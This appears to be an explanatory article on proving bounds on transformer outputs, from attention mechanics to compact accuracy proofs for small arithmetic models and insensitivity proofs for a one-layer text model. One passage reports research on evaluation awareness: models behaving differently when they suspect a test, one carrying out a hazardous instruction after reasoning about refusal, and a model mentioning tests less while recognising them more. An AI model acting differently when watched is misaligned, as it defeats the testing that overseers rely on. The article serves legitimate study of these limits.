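# Formal bounds on what transformer models output

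## What a guarantee about a transformer's output says

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes how probable each possible next symbol is. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most of what people know about their behaviour comes from running them on a collection of inputs and recording the outputs. A smaller body of work tries to prove facts about the outputs from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from its training data, or from a statistical argument about samples of its output. The result is usually a bound, which is a proven upper or lower limit on some quantity, such as the model's accuracy or the probability of a harmful answer. Researchers have complete proofs for some toy transformers. The results for full-size language models are weaker, and they differ from one another in strength and in what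 they establish.

### From tokens to an output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the dominant variant is now the decoder-only transformer, which generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can take as input and produce as output. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2, 50,280 for OLMo 3 and 200,019 for gpt-oss.

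The computation begins with the embedding, in which the model replaces each token with its own column of a learned matrix, a vector of several hundred to about 16,000 numbers. This vector doesn't encode the token's place in the sequence, so simple designs add a second vector that represents the position.

These vectors, one for each position in the text, then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes a result from the vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

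A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The attention score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function named softmax converts the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

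Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention divides the scores by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where small changes in the scores barely change its output, which hampers training. In a language model, a mask also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero, so each position uses only itself and the text before it. Most models run several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices.

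Softmax itself is a short formula. For a list of scores z,

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to all three leaves the weights unchanged. Each extra point of gap between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by e, about 2.7.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In GPT-style models, layer normalisation comes before both the attention and the MLP. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts the result by learned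 constants. This makes proofs harder because the divisor changes with the input.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax is used again here, to turn the logits into probabilities. The pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) then samples the next token with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the token's softmax probability and τ is a setting called temperature. At τ = 1 it uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the leading token. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, its share rises from 0.67 to 0.87 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0 the program takes the token with the highest logit, with no randomness. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so the probability of a whole answer is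 the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The exponential function is never zero, so in exact arithmetic, every string of tokens has a positive probability at any temperature above zero. Unless something outside the model blocks a given sentence, a proof at these temperatures can show only that the probability of producing it is small. A proof that the model itself will never produce the sentence is possible only at temperature zero.

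### Why testing cannot cover the inputs

If a developer runs a model on 10,000 prompts and sees no failure, extending that result to any other prompt requires a further assumption. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has ever run. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that some verification methods in effect execute the network on an infinite set of inputs at once and check that a property holds for all of them.

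If a transformer has few enough possible inputs, testing it on all of them proves or disproves a claim about its output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked with a transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and a computer can test them all.

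A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens allow 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A machine that had run a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss, the number of inputs rises to about 10⁵³⁰¹. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* describes models that accept a million tokens, for which the exponent is in the millions. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each of the 1,000 positions, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs. There are also too many possible outputs to check one by one, since an answer of 100 tokens can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

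People want guarantees mainly because tests miss some failures. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly not appear in a thousand trials, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily. Users also send inputs unlike anything in the test set, sometimes deliberately. A newer worry is that models may behave differently when they are being tested. Safety benchmarks assume that behaviour in a test represents behaviour in use, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls a "silent assumption". In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes.

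That comparison is only a correlation, and in one episode from the same benchmark, the model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" response to a test and then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. Experiments that intervene inside the model are better evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the size and even the direction of such effects differ between models. Transcripts are also becoming less useful for detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The same paper reports UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards,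 identified test situations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

A proof worked out from a model's weights covers every input in its set, so it holds even if the model behaves differently on inputs that look like a test. A bound based on sampling covers only the population of prompts that the sample came from. If those prompts look like a test, the bound may not hold for prompts that don't.

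### Sound, tight, vacuous

A method is sound if its bounds are always correct when its assumptions hold. A sound verifier confirms only true properties, while a complete one confirms every true property (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Many methods are sound but not complete. One example is the algorithm in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025), which checks whether a fixed piece of text makes a model's output independent of the rest of the input. It returns "Overwhelmed", which amounts to a proof, or "Inconclusive", which leaves the question open.

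Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A method that returns "accuracy is at least 0%" for every model is sound, but its bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what was already known. A bound is tight when it is close to the true value. Gross and colleagues measure tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy, so a proven lower bound of 95% for a model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.96, and a vacuous bound scores zero.

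Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation, run on the weights of *any* model of the given design, yields a number no higher than that model's accuracy. The second, called the certificate, is the record of running that computation on one particular model, which anyone who doubts the bound can check. For the model that picks the largest of four numbers, the crudest certificate would be a list of all 16.8 million outputs with a count of the correct ones.

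A black-box method, which sees only inputs and outputs, can produce such a list. A white-box method reads the weights and internal activations. For example, it can use an attention head's matrices to calculate how much attention weight each number can receive. Whether a method is white-box is separate from whether it is rigorous. Running the model on every input is a black-box method, and it gives an exact proof. A mechanistic interpretation, an account of the algorithm a trained network carries out that is read off its weights, is white-box but remains a hypothesis until someone derives a bound from it.

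### Kinds of claim

The strongest kind of claim is a worst-case guarantee, which means that the output has a certain property for every input in a stated set. The set may be small, such as one sentence and all versions of it with a word swapped for a synonym, or large, such as all texts of a given length that start with a given passage.

An average-case guarantee concerns the mean over a distribution. In the template that Gross and colleagues use, it reads

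E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is a random input, l the correct answer, M(t) the model's output, f a scoring rule and b the bound. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is the accuracy. This kind of statement leaves open where the errors lie. A proof of 99.9% accuracy on the 16.8 million inputs above is compatible with nearly 17,000 wrong answers, and someone who gets to choose the input can go looking for them. In other cases the average runs over random weights instead of random inputs, and the result then describes a typical network of some design and no network in particular.

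Some guarantees bound a probability with a stated confidence. Suppose someone samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and none is harmful. A classical statistical interval then puts the probability of a harmful answer at no more than about 0.53%, with 99% confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to language models. The 99% describes the procedure. If a great many people repeated it, at most about one in a hundred would get an interval that misses the true probability. The lower end of the interval is zero, which adds no information because a probability can't be negative.

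The last kind of result is an estimate with no guarantee. Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the model's results over randomly drawn inputs, gives such an estimate unless somebody adds a confidence interval. So does a formula based on an approximation whose error nobody has bounded. Nazeri and colleagues place most earlier work on rare harmful outputs in this group. An estimate can easily be closer to the truth than the best available bound, but it may also be badly off without any sign of it. Researchers disagree about whether to ask for an estimate or a bound.

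### Four questions for every case

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program computes the factorial function. He could do this because mathematics defines the factorial exactly. Correct translations and helpful answers have no such definition, and Albarghouthi concludes that proving a network fully correct at tasks like these is unrealistic. Researchers can still prove narrower properties, each of which needs a specification, a precise statement of what must hold. For harmful text, the specification is usually another system. Nazeri and colleagues have a classifier or a human moderator label each answer, so their bounds apply strictly to the labels and don't account for kinds of harm that the classifier overlooks.

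A guarantee applies only to the set or distribution of inputs in its theorem, which may be very different from what users type. Accuracy on sequences of numbers drawn uniformly at random is a convenient quantity to bound, but people do not write uniformly random text. A result for one prompt does not cover other prompts.

A guarantee applies only to the model it was proved for. Some proofs concern a network with a single layer, others a simplified design without an MLP or layer normalisation. Sampling settings also matter. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt, they found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Proofs also normally treat the weights and activations as real numbers, whereas computers round, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0,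 while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this to build networks that behave well in real arithmetic but misbehave in one particular computing environment, and these networks fooled every verifier they tried. "Sound" therefore nearly always refers to the model in real arithmetic, not the model as it runs on a computer, although the result does not show that ordinary rounding invalidates ordinary proofs, because the networks were adversarial constructions.

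Guarantees differ in how much computation they take and how tight they are. A vacuous bound takes none. Running the model on every input gives the exact answer, but for a language model this takes more computation than anyone has. Practical methods fall between these extremes. Gross and colleagues measure theirs by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the certificate, and by how fast that number grows with the size of the model and its input. Tightness is harder to measure for large models because the true value is unknown. People have to compare the bound with an estimate from sampling, and the comparison is only as accurate as the estimate.

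## Proving the accuracy of small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks

Each extra input token multiplies the computation needed to test a model on every possible input by the size of the vocabulary. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding a model's inner workings could reduce the computation needed for a proof of its accuracy. Their transformer for picking the largest of four numbers has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. Its matrices hold 8,320 weights. Each number from 0 to 63 is a single token, and the model's answer is the number with the highest logit at the last position.

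The researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points. Each was trained on 384,000 random inputs, under 2.5% of the possible ones, in less than an hour on an ordinary processor. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly. The researchers then devised 102 ways to prove a lower bound on that accuracy and applied them to every model. They call the proofs that take little computation "compact proofs". Later papers have applied the method to other tasks.

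### Why the length of a proof is a computing cost

Each proof combines a calculation C on a model's weights with a general argument that the result is a lower bound on accuracy for any model of this design. Running C on the trained model M gives the bound b = C(M) on its accuracy over inputs drawn uniformly at random. A crude choice of C makes b low, but the bound is still valid.

The general argument does not change with the model, and it is shorter than the list of weights of any sizeable model. The record of the calculation is much longer and grows with the model, so the researchers use the number of arithmetic operations in C as the length of the proof. This number is also a fair measure of the work needed to check the proof, since a sceptic has to go through the record step by step.

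The effort of finding a proof does not count toward its length. Some proofs below use a table of numbers that, in the simplest implementation, takes longer to compute than running the model on every input, but only storing and checking the table adds to the proof's length. Similarly, the factors of a large number may be hard to find but quick to check by multiplying them.

### What the models learned

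To find a calculation that takes less compute, the researchers first worked out what the models do. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the logits are a sum of contributions along a few separate paths. The query and key matrices (together, the QK circuit) determine how much weight each number receives. The value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what a number adds to the logits when it receives weight. The last number also contributes to the logits through a direct path that bypasses the attention head.

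Apart from small effects of position, the QK circuit is a 64-by-64 table. Each row corresponds to the last number in the input, each column corresponds to the number that receives attention, and each entry is the attention score before division by √d. The rows are nearly identical, and the scores in each row rise steadily from small numbers to large ones.

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and gives each pattern a size, called its singular value. Across the 151 models, the first singular value of the table is about 7,800 and the second is about 13. The first pattern therefore accounts for nearly everything in the table, and it depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention.

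After division by √d, increasing a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its score. Softmax turns a gap of 1.24 into a factor of about 3.4, so the weight grows exponentially with the number. If the input is 10, 25, 30 and 40, the 40 receives over 200,000 times the weight of the 30. Inputs are harder when other numbers are close to the largest one. With one 40 and three 39s, the 40 receives only about 53% of the weight.

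The OV circuit is also a 64-by-64 table, and its large entries lie on the diagonal. On average, attending to a number raises that number's logit by 21.7 more than any other, so the head in effect copies whatever it attends to. The copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. Position and the direct path have little effect. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, mean accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

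### Pessimal ablation

Researchers often check an interpretation with an ablation, which means setting a component to zero and measuring the model again. They also replace components with their average values, or with values recorded on other inputs. If performance barely changes, the component probably doesn't matter much. But the result applies only to the replacement values they tried.

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as *pessimal* ablations. The proofs replace the unexplained part of the model with whichever of its possible values most favors a wrong answer. If the correct answer still has the highest logit, it will also have the highest logit with the real values. For example, the order of the four input numbers slightly affects the logits, and a proof that tracked this effect exactly would have to treat every ordering separately. Proofs that use less computation instead calculate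 the most that position could raise a wrong answer's logit relative to the correct one, and assume that effect in every case.

The proof can only underestimate the model's accuracy. Some inputs that the model answers correctly fail the stricter check and are counted as errors, so the bound is too low by the fraction of inputs miscounted this way.

### The cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. A much shorter proof uses a property of softmax that the researchers call convexity.

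A model trained to output the largest number in its input answers correctly if, for every wrong answer, the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's logit is negative. Attention's contribution to this gap is an average of the contributions from each input number, weighted by softmax. An average can't exceed its largest term, so assuming that all the weight falls on the input number that raises the gap most gives a valid upper bound. However, this bound only proves an accuracy of 0%, because a model that gives no weight to the largest number can't identify it. The proof also has to account for the weight that the largest number receives.

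Suppose the largest number has an unnormalized softmax weight of 10 and contributes −10 to the gap. Two other positions are open, and each can hold x, with weight 1 and contribution +4, or y, with weight 3 and contribution +2. With two x's, the weighted average is (−100 + 8)/12, or about −7.7. With two y's, it is (−100 + 12)/16, or −5.5. With one of each, it is (−100 + 4 + 6)/14, or about −6.4, which lies between the other two.

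The mixed case never falls outside the range of the other two, because its numerator is the average of their numerators and its denominator is the average of their denominators. The paper proves that this also holds when positions affect the weights. So if the model is right with two x's and with two y's, it is also right with one of each, and there is no need to run that input. The example also shows why the number with the largest contribution isn't always the most harmful. Here y contributes less harm per unit of weight than x, but it draws more weight away from the right answer.

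It is therefore enough to check "pure" inputs, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that fills the remaining positions. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 12, and the first three positions hold one 40 and two smaller numbers. The calculation tries each smaller number (0 to 39) in both open positions at once. If 35 of them pass, every combination of those 35 also passes, whichever of the first three positions holds the 40, so 40 checks certify 3 × 35² = 3,675 inputs.

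The number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size because the proof checks each combination of the largest number, the last number and a third number. For the four-number models, this cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and gives an average lower bound of 0.953 on accuracy. The models' true accuracy is 0.9992, so the worst-case assumptions lower the bound by about 4.6 percentage points.

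The saving in computation matters more for longer inputs. The researchers also trained models to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof gave average lower bounds on accuracy of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. Only the cubic proof is feasible at that length, and the true accuracy is only estimated from samples.

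### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

A calculation that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to treat many third numbers at once. The learned algorithm suggests a way to do this. A number just below the largest receives about a third as much weight as the largest and can shift a wrong logit by about 13 in the model that the researchers examined most closely. The shift falls to about 1.1 for a number three below the largest and about 0.3 for a number four below, so the exact value of a number that far below hardly matters.

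For each combination of largest number and last number, the proof uses a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5. If all the other numbers are at least that far below the largest, a single worst-case check covers them together. Otherwise, the proof counts the input as wrong without checking it. This rule alone counts about 6.9% of inputs as wrong.

The proof also has to combine quantities that share a variable, and handling them separately can make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose the proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every triple would take too much computation. When y is 1, let f be 9 or 11, depending on x, and let g be 0. When y is 2, let f be −1 or 1, depending on x, and let g be 10. The true minimum is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives −1 + 0 = −1, which no triple attains, because it uses y = 2 in f and y = 1 in g.

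The "mean+diff" trick replaces f with its average over x, finds the smallest sum, and then adds the worst deviation from the average:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [mean of f over x + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − mean of f over x]

In the example, the first term on the right is 10 and the second is −1, so the bound is 9, which is exact. The trick helps when f varies little with x, and the interpretation shows which parts of the model meet this condition. The sub-cubic proof gives an average bound of 0.702 with the trick and 0.349 without it.

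Computing the full table of attention scores requires multiplying four matrices together. A proof can save further computation by computing only the rank-one pattern from the leading singular value and bounding the size of everything left over. The researchers tried several such bounds. One uses only the largest singular value of the leftover part. Another, usually better, uses the spread of the entries in each row of a matrix. They treated the direct path in the same way.

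| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Rank-one attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Rank-one attention scores, singular values only | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Approximate direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Approximate direct path, singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |
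| Attention matrices never multiplied together | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
| The same, with approximate direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The bound of 0.0000034 amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. There are 57 inputs that repeat a single number from 7 to 63, and these easy cases are presumably the only ones the proof can certify.

The operation counts hardly change in the table rows below the cubic proof. All these proofs still multiply out the OV circuit, which the researchers found no way to avoid, so reducing computation elsewhere saves little in a model this small. Their advantage is that the computation needed to check attention would grow more slowly in a larger model. The last rows of the table are therefore weak evidence that the method would work at larger scale. They show that most of the bound disappears when less computation is allowed for one component.

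Gross and colleagues argue that the trade-off also measures understanding. They count the values that the interpretation leaves open and a proof must compute directly. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰ open, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the proofs that need less computation 2¹² or 2¹³. Among proofs of one type, the bound also tends to be tighter for models whose attention table is closer to rank one, which the interpretation describes best. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness. Across all types the correlation reverses, and proofs that use more of the interpretation have looser bounds. The researchers attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of the model usually leaves something out and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing.

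### Small errors that add up

The worst-case assumption weakens a bound most when errors pass through several steps. Suppose one step adds 100 terms, each with an error of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total error is typically about 0.1. If nothing is known about the signs, the proof must allow for the case where they all agree, which gives a total error of 1.

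A second step then adds up 100 such results, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. The typical error is again about 0.1, but the worst case is 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10. The typical error stays about the same with each further step of this kind, but the provable worst case grows tenfold, reaching 100 after the third.

Something similar happens in the four-number models. The attention table is a product of four matrices: two versions of the embedding matrix, the query matrix and the key matrix. After the researchers removed the leading patterns from each, the leftovers looked like noise. In the model they examined most closely, the product of the four leftovers changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. A step from one number to the next changes the attention score by about 7, so the true error is about a quarter of a step.

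Calculating the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which the proof is meant to avoid. Bounding each matrix by its largest singular value and multiplying the four results gives a limit of 43, or about six steps. A method that works through the matrices one at a time using the spread of their rows gives 97. The Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size that takes little computation, gives 2,732. The whole range from 0 to 63 corresponds to only about 440, so a limit of 2,732 doesn't rule out the model ranking the smallest number above the largest. The best of the methods that take less computation gave 5.67, but it required multiplying some of the matrices together.

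A trained model's weights are fixed numbers, so proving that the leftovers' errors cancel like random noise would require ruling out every harmful pattern in those weights. In this model, the leftovers weren't entirely random. When the researchers shuffled the leftovers' entries, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained model's 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so treating the leftovers as noise would have understated the error by almost a third. The researchers suspect that training allowed larger errors for larger numbers, where the runner-up is usually further away.

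All of this concerns a single attention head. Gross and colleagues speculate that many deeper networks may have no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a proof would have to assume that errors do build up. They suggest that researchers may have to estimate the typical case instead of bounding the worst case.

### Ranking interpretations by their bounds

If a better interpretation gives a better bound, proofs can help to settle disputes about how a network works. One such dispute concerned networks that learn group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to a few conditions. For example, the group S₅ consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two rearrangements and must output their combination, so there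 are 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with each candidate answer. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and described a different algorithm based on cosets, which are families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. On this account, each neuron responds to whether the answer lies in a certain coset, and the network combines these responses.

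Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that the weights contain small sets of vectors that the rearrangements permute among themselves, a structure both accounts had missed. For S₅, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. In an idealised network built exactly on this pattern, the score for answer z, given inputs x and y, depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. Any two input pairs therefore produce the same scores in a different order, so if the idealised network gets one pair right, it gets all 14,400 right.

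Trained networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the proof compares each one with its idealised version. It calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest in the idealised network. For every pair of inputs, it also computes an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is 10 and the limit is 7, the real network must also be right, but if the limit is 12, the proof counts the pair as an error. A false interpretation can't inflate the result, because a poor match between the ideal and real networks only increases the limit.

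Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 networks trained on S₅. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention, so they aren't transformers. Brute force took 2.20 seconds and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The proof based on the new interpretation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for roughly half. The proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

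The researchers learned from the failed proofs which networks they didn't yet understand. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. Some networks lacked some of the expected neurons, and in others a vector that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55% of networks with neither defect.

A high bound is stronger evidence for an interpretation than a bound of zero is against it, because a zero may result from how the informal description was turned into a calculation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The usual alternative, altering a network's internal values and observing the effect on its output, can instead lend support to a wrong interpretation. Stander and colleagues had used this method to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues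 applied it to a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction.

### Adding an MLP

The models that pick the largest number have no MLP, although MLPs hold a large share of the weights in most language models. MLPs are harder to summarise because a nonlinear function such as ReLU between matrix multiplications prevents them from being combined into a single matrix. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They held the attention weights constant, so the only nonlinear part of each model is its MLP, which has 512 neurons.

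Earlier researchers had established most of the algorithm. The model places each number a on a circle, at an angle ka, for a few values of k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2, half the required angle, and the MLP doubles it. The earlier evidence for the doubling came from running the MLP on every possible input, and nobody had explained how the neurons double the angle.

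Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Apart from a scaling factor shared by all the neurons, their sum approximates

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct sum.

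Calculus gives a bound on the error of such an approximation. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The first half is linear and easy to compute directly, so the proof needs to bound only the error in the second. For that half, the slope of the curve that the rectangles approximate never exceeds 2, so at a distance δ from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2δ. Adding these errors across all the rectangles gives a bound that doesn't depend on a, b or c, so a single pass over the 512 neurons covers every input.

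For the model the paper examines in detail, the error bound is between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on k. The bound is not vacuous, because it is below 100%, but the actual error is only 3% to 5%. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, and neighbouring errors partly cancel. The researchers know this but have no computationally efficient way to calculate how much cancels, so the proof has to ignore the cancellation. The leftover attention matrices pose the same difficulty.

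Of 151 models trained from different starting points, 100 had neurons that all used matching frequencies for their inputs and outputs. Those 100 models gave 358 pairs of a model and a value of k, and in 82% of the pairs all the measured errors were below 10%. The median bound on the error for this group was 40%, about half of the 85% that a naive method gives. These figures describe only the error of the integration. Bounding how often the model adds correctly would also require tracing how that error affects the final choice of answer.

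### How far the method has reached

The proofs by Gross et al., Wu et al. and Yip et al. all concern networks with one layer or one hidden layer, trained on tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Gross et al. call it an open question whether the approach can work for larger models. They think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can interpret large models accurately enough, and they present compact proofs as a way to measure progress in interpretation rather than as a way to achieve it.

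In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to two layers by using statistics instead of proof. They trained a transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the formula clause by clause, and the second tries possible assignments of true and false to the variables. They tested each step of this interpretation on a sample of formulas, both by comparing it with the model's internal values and by substituting it for the corresponding part of the model. A confidence interval bounds how often the interpretation and the model disagree on formulas drawn from the same distribution.

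Palumbo and colleagues tested the steps together as well as one by one, because good agreement at each step guarantees little about the whole. If a model has 100 components and the interpretation of each is wrong on 1% of inputs, those errors could in the worst case fall on different inputs and cover all of them. They note that limits derived from separate components become meaningless when a model has enough components, a problem avoided by measuring the combined error directly.

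## Proving that a one-layer text model ignores part of its input

Unlike the arithmetic tasks, ordinary text has no correct answers to check a model against, so a proof about a text model needs a property that doesn't depend on them. Stambler and colleagues chose insensitivity. Their algorithm takes a trained transformer and a fixed piece of text, and tries to prove that the next token stays the same no matter what other text someone adds.

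The input has three parts: a fixed string s, a free string t and a fixed final token q. The model is "overwhelmed" by s if it gives the same next token for every t up to a chosen length. The researchers fix q because the model computes its output at the last position, where q strongly influences the result. They also set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

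With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 20 free positions allow more than 10⁸⁹ strings, far too many to test. The algorithm's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of fixed tokens plus the cube of the number of free ones. Each run covers free strings of a single length, so a proof for every length up to 20 requires one run per length and a check that all the runs give the same token.

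### The half-gap test

The proof compares two quantities. The worst-case deviation, W, is the most that any single logit can differ between two inputs that share s and q:

W = max |logitᵢ(s + t + q) − logitᵢ(s + t′ + q)|

where the maximum runs over all free strings t and t′ and all tokens i in the vocabulary. The peak-to-peak difference is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on one particular input. If W is less than half of this gap on any one input, s overwhelms the model.

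Suppose that token k has the highest logit on some input and leads the next token by G. Replacing the free string with any other lowers the logit of k by at most W and raises the logit of any other token by at most W. Token k therefore still leads by at least G − 2W, which is positive whenever W is less than G/2. For example, if the top two logits are 12 and 9 and no logit can move by more than 1.4, the leader stays at 10.6 or above and every other token stays at 10.4 or below.

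Measuring the gap takes one run of the model. Finding W exactly would require running the model on every free string, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound on W from the weights. If this bound is below half the gap, the algorithm returns "Overwhelmed". Otherwise it returns "Inconclusive", either because the model does respond to the free text or because the bound is too loose.

*KVFocus* (2026) uses the same test to show that a model's next token stays the same when a program reuses stored results from an earlier computation. At temperatures above zero, small changes in the logits still alter the probabilities a little. *KVFocus* notes that the probabilities change by at most a constant times the largest logit change divided by the temperature.

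### From the weights to a bound

In the model's single layer, attention and the MLP both take the same normalised vectors as input. The model adds their outputs to those vectors and multiplies the result by a final matrix to get the logits. It represents position with rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The free tokens can affect the logits at the last position through normalisation and attention.

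The first step is normalisation. Most language models normalise the vector at each position separately. Stambler and colleagues' model instead takes the mean and variance of each vector entry over the whole text. Changing a free token therefore slightly changes the vectors of all the other tokens, including the last one. In a one-layer model with the usual design, the last token's normalised vector wouldn't depend on the free tokens, and this step would take much less work.

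Normalisation multiplies each entry by one number and adds another, and the algorithm calculates how far these two numbers can vary. The fixed tokens' contribution to the mean is known, and each free token contributes a value between the lowest and highest that the entry takes across the vocabulary. With 400 fixed tokens (including the last one), 20 free tokens and an entry that ranges from −1 to 1, the free tokens can move the mean by at most 40/420, or about 0.095. The algorithm bounds the variance in a similar way.

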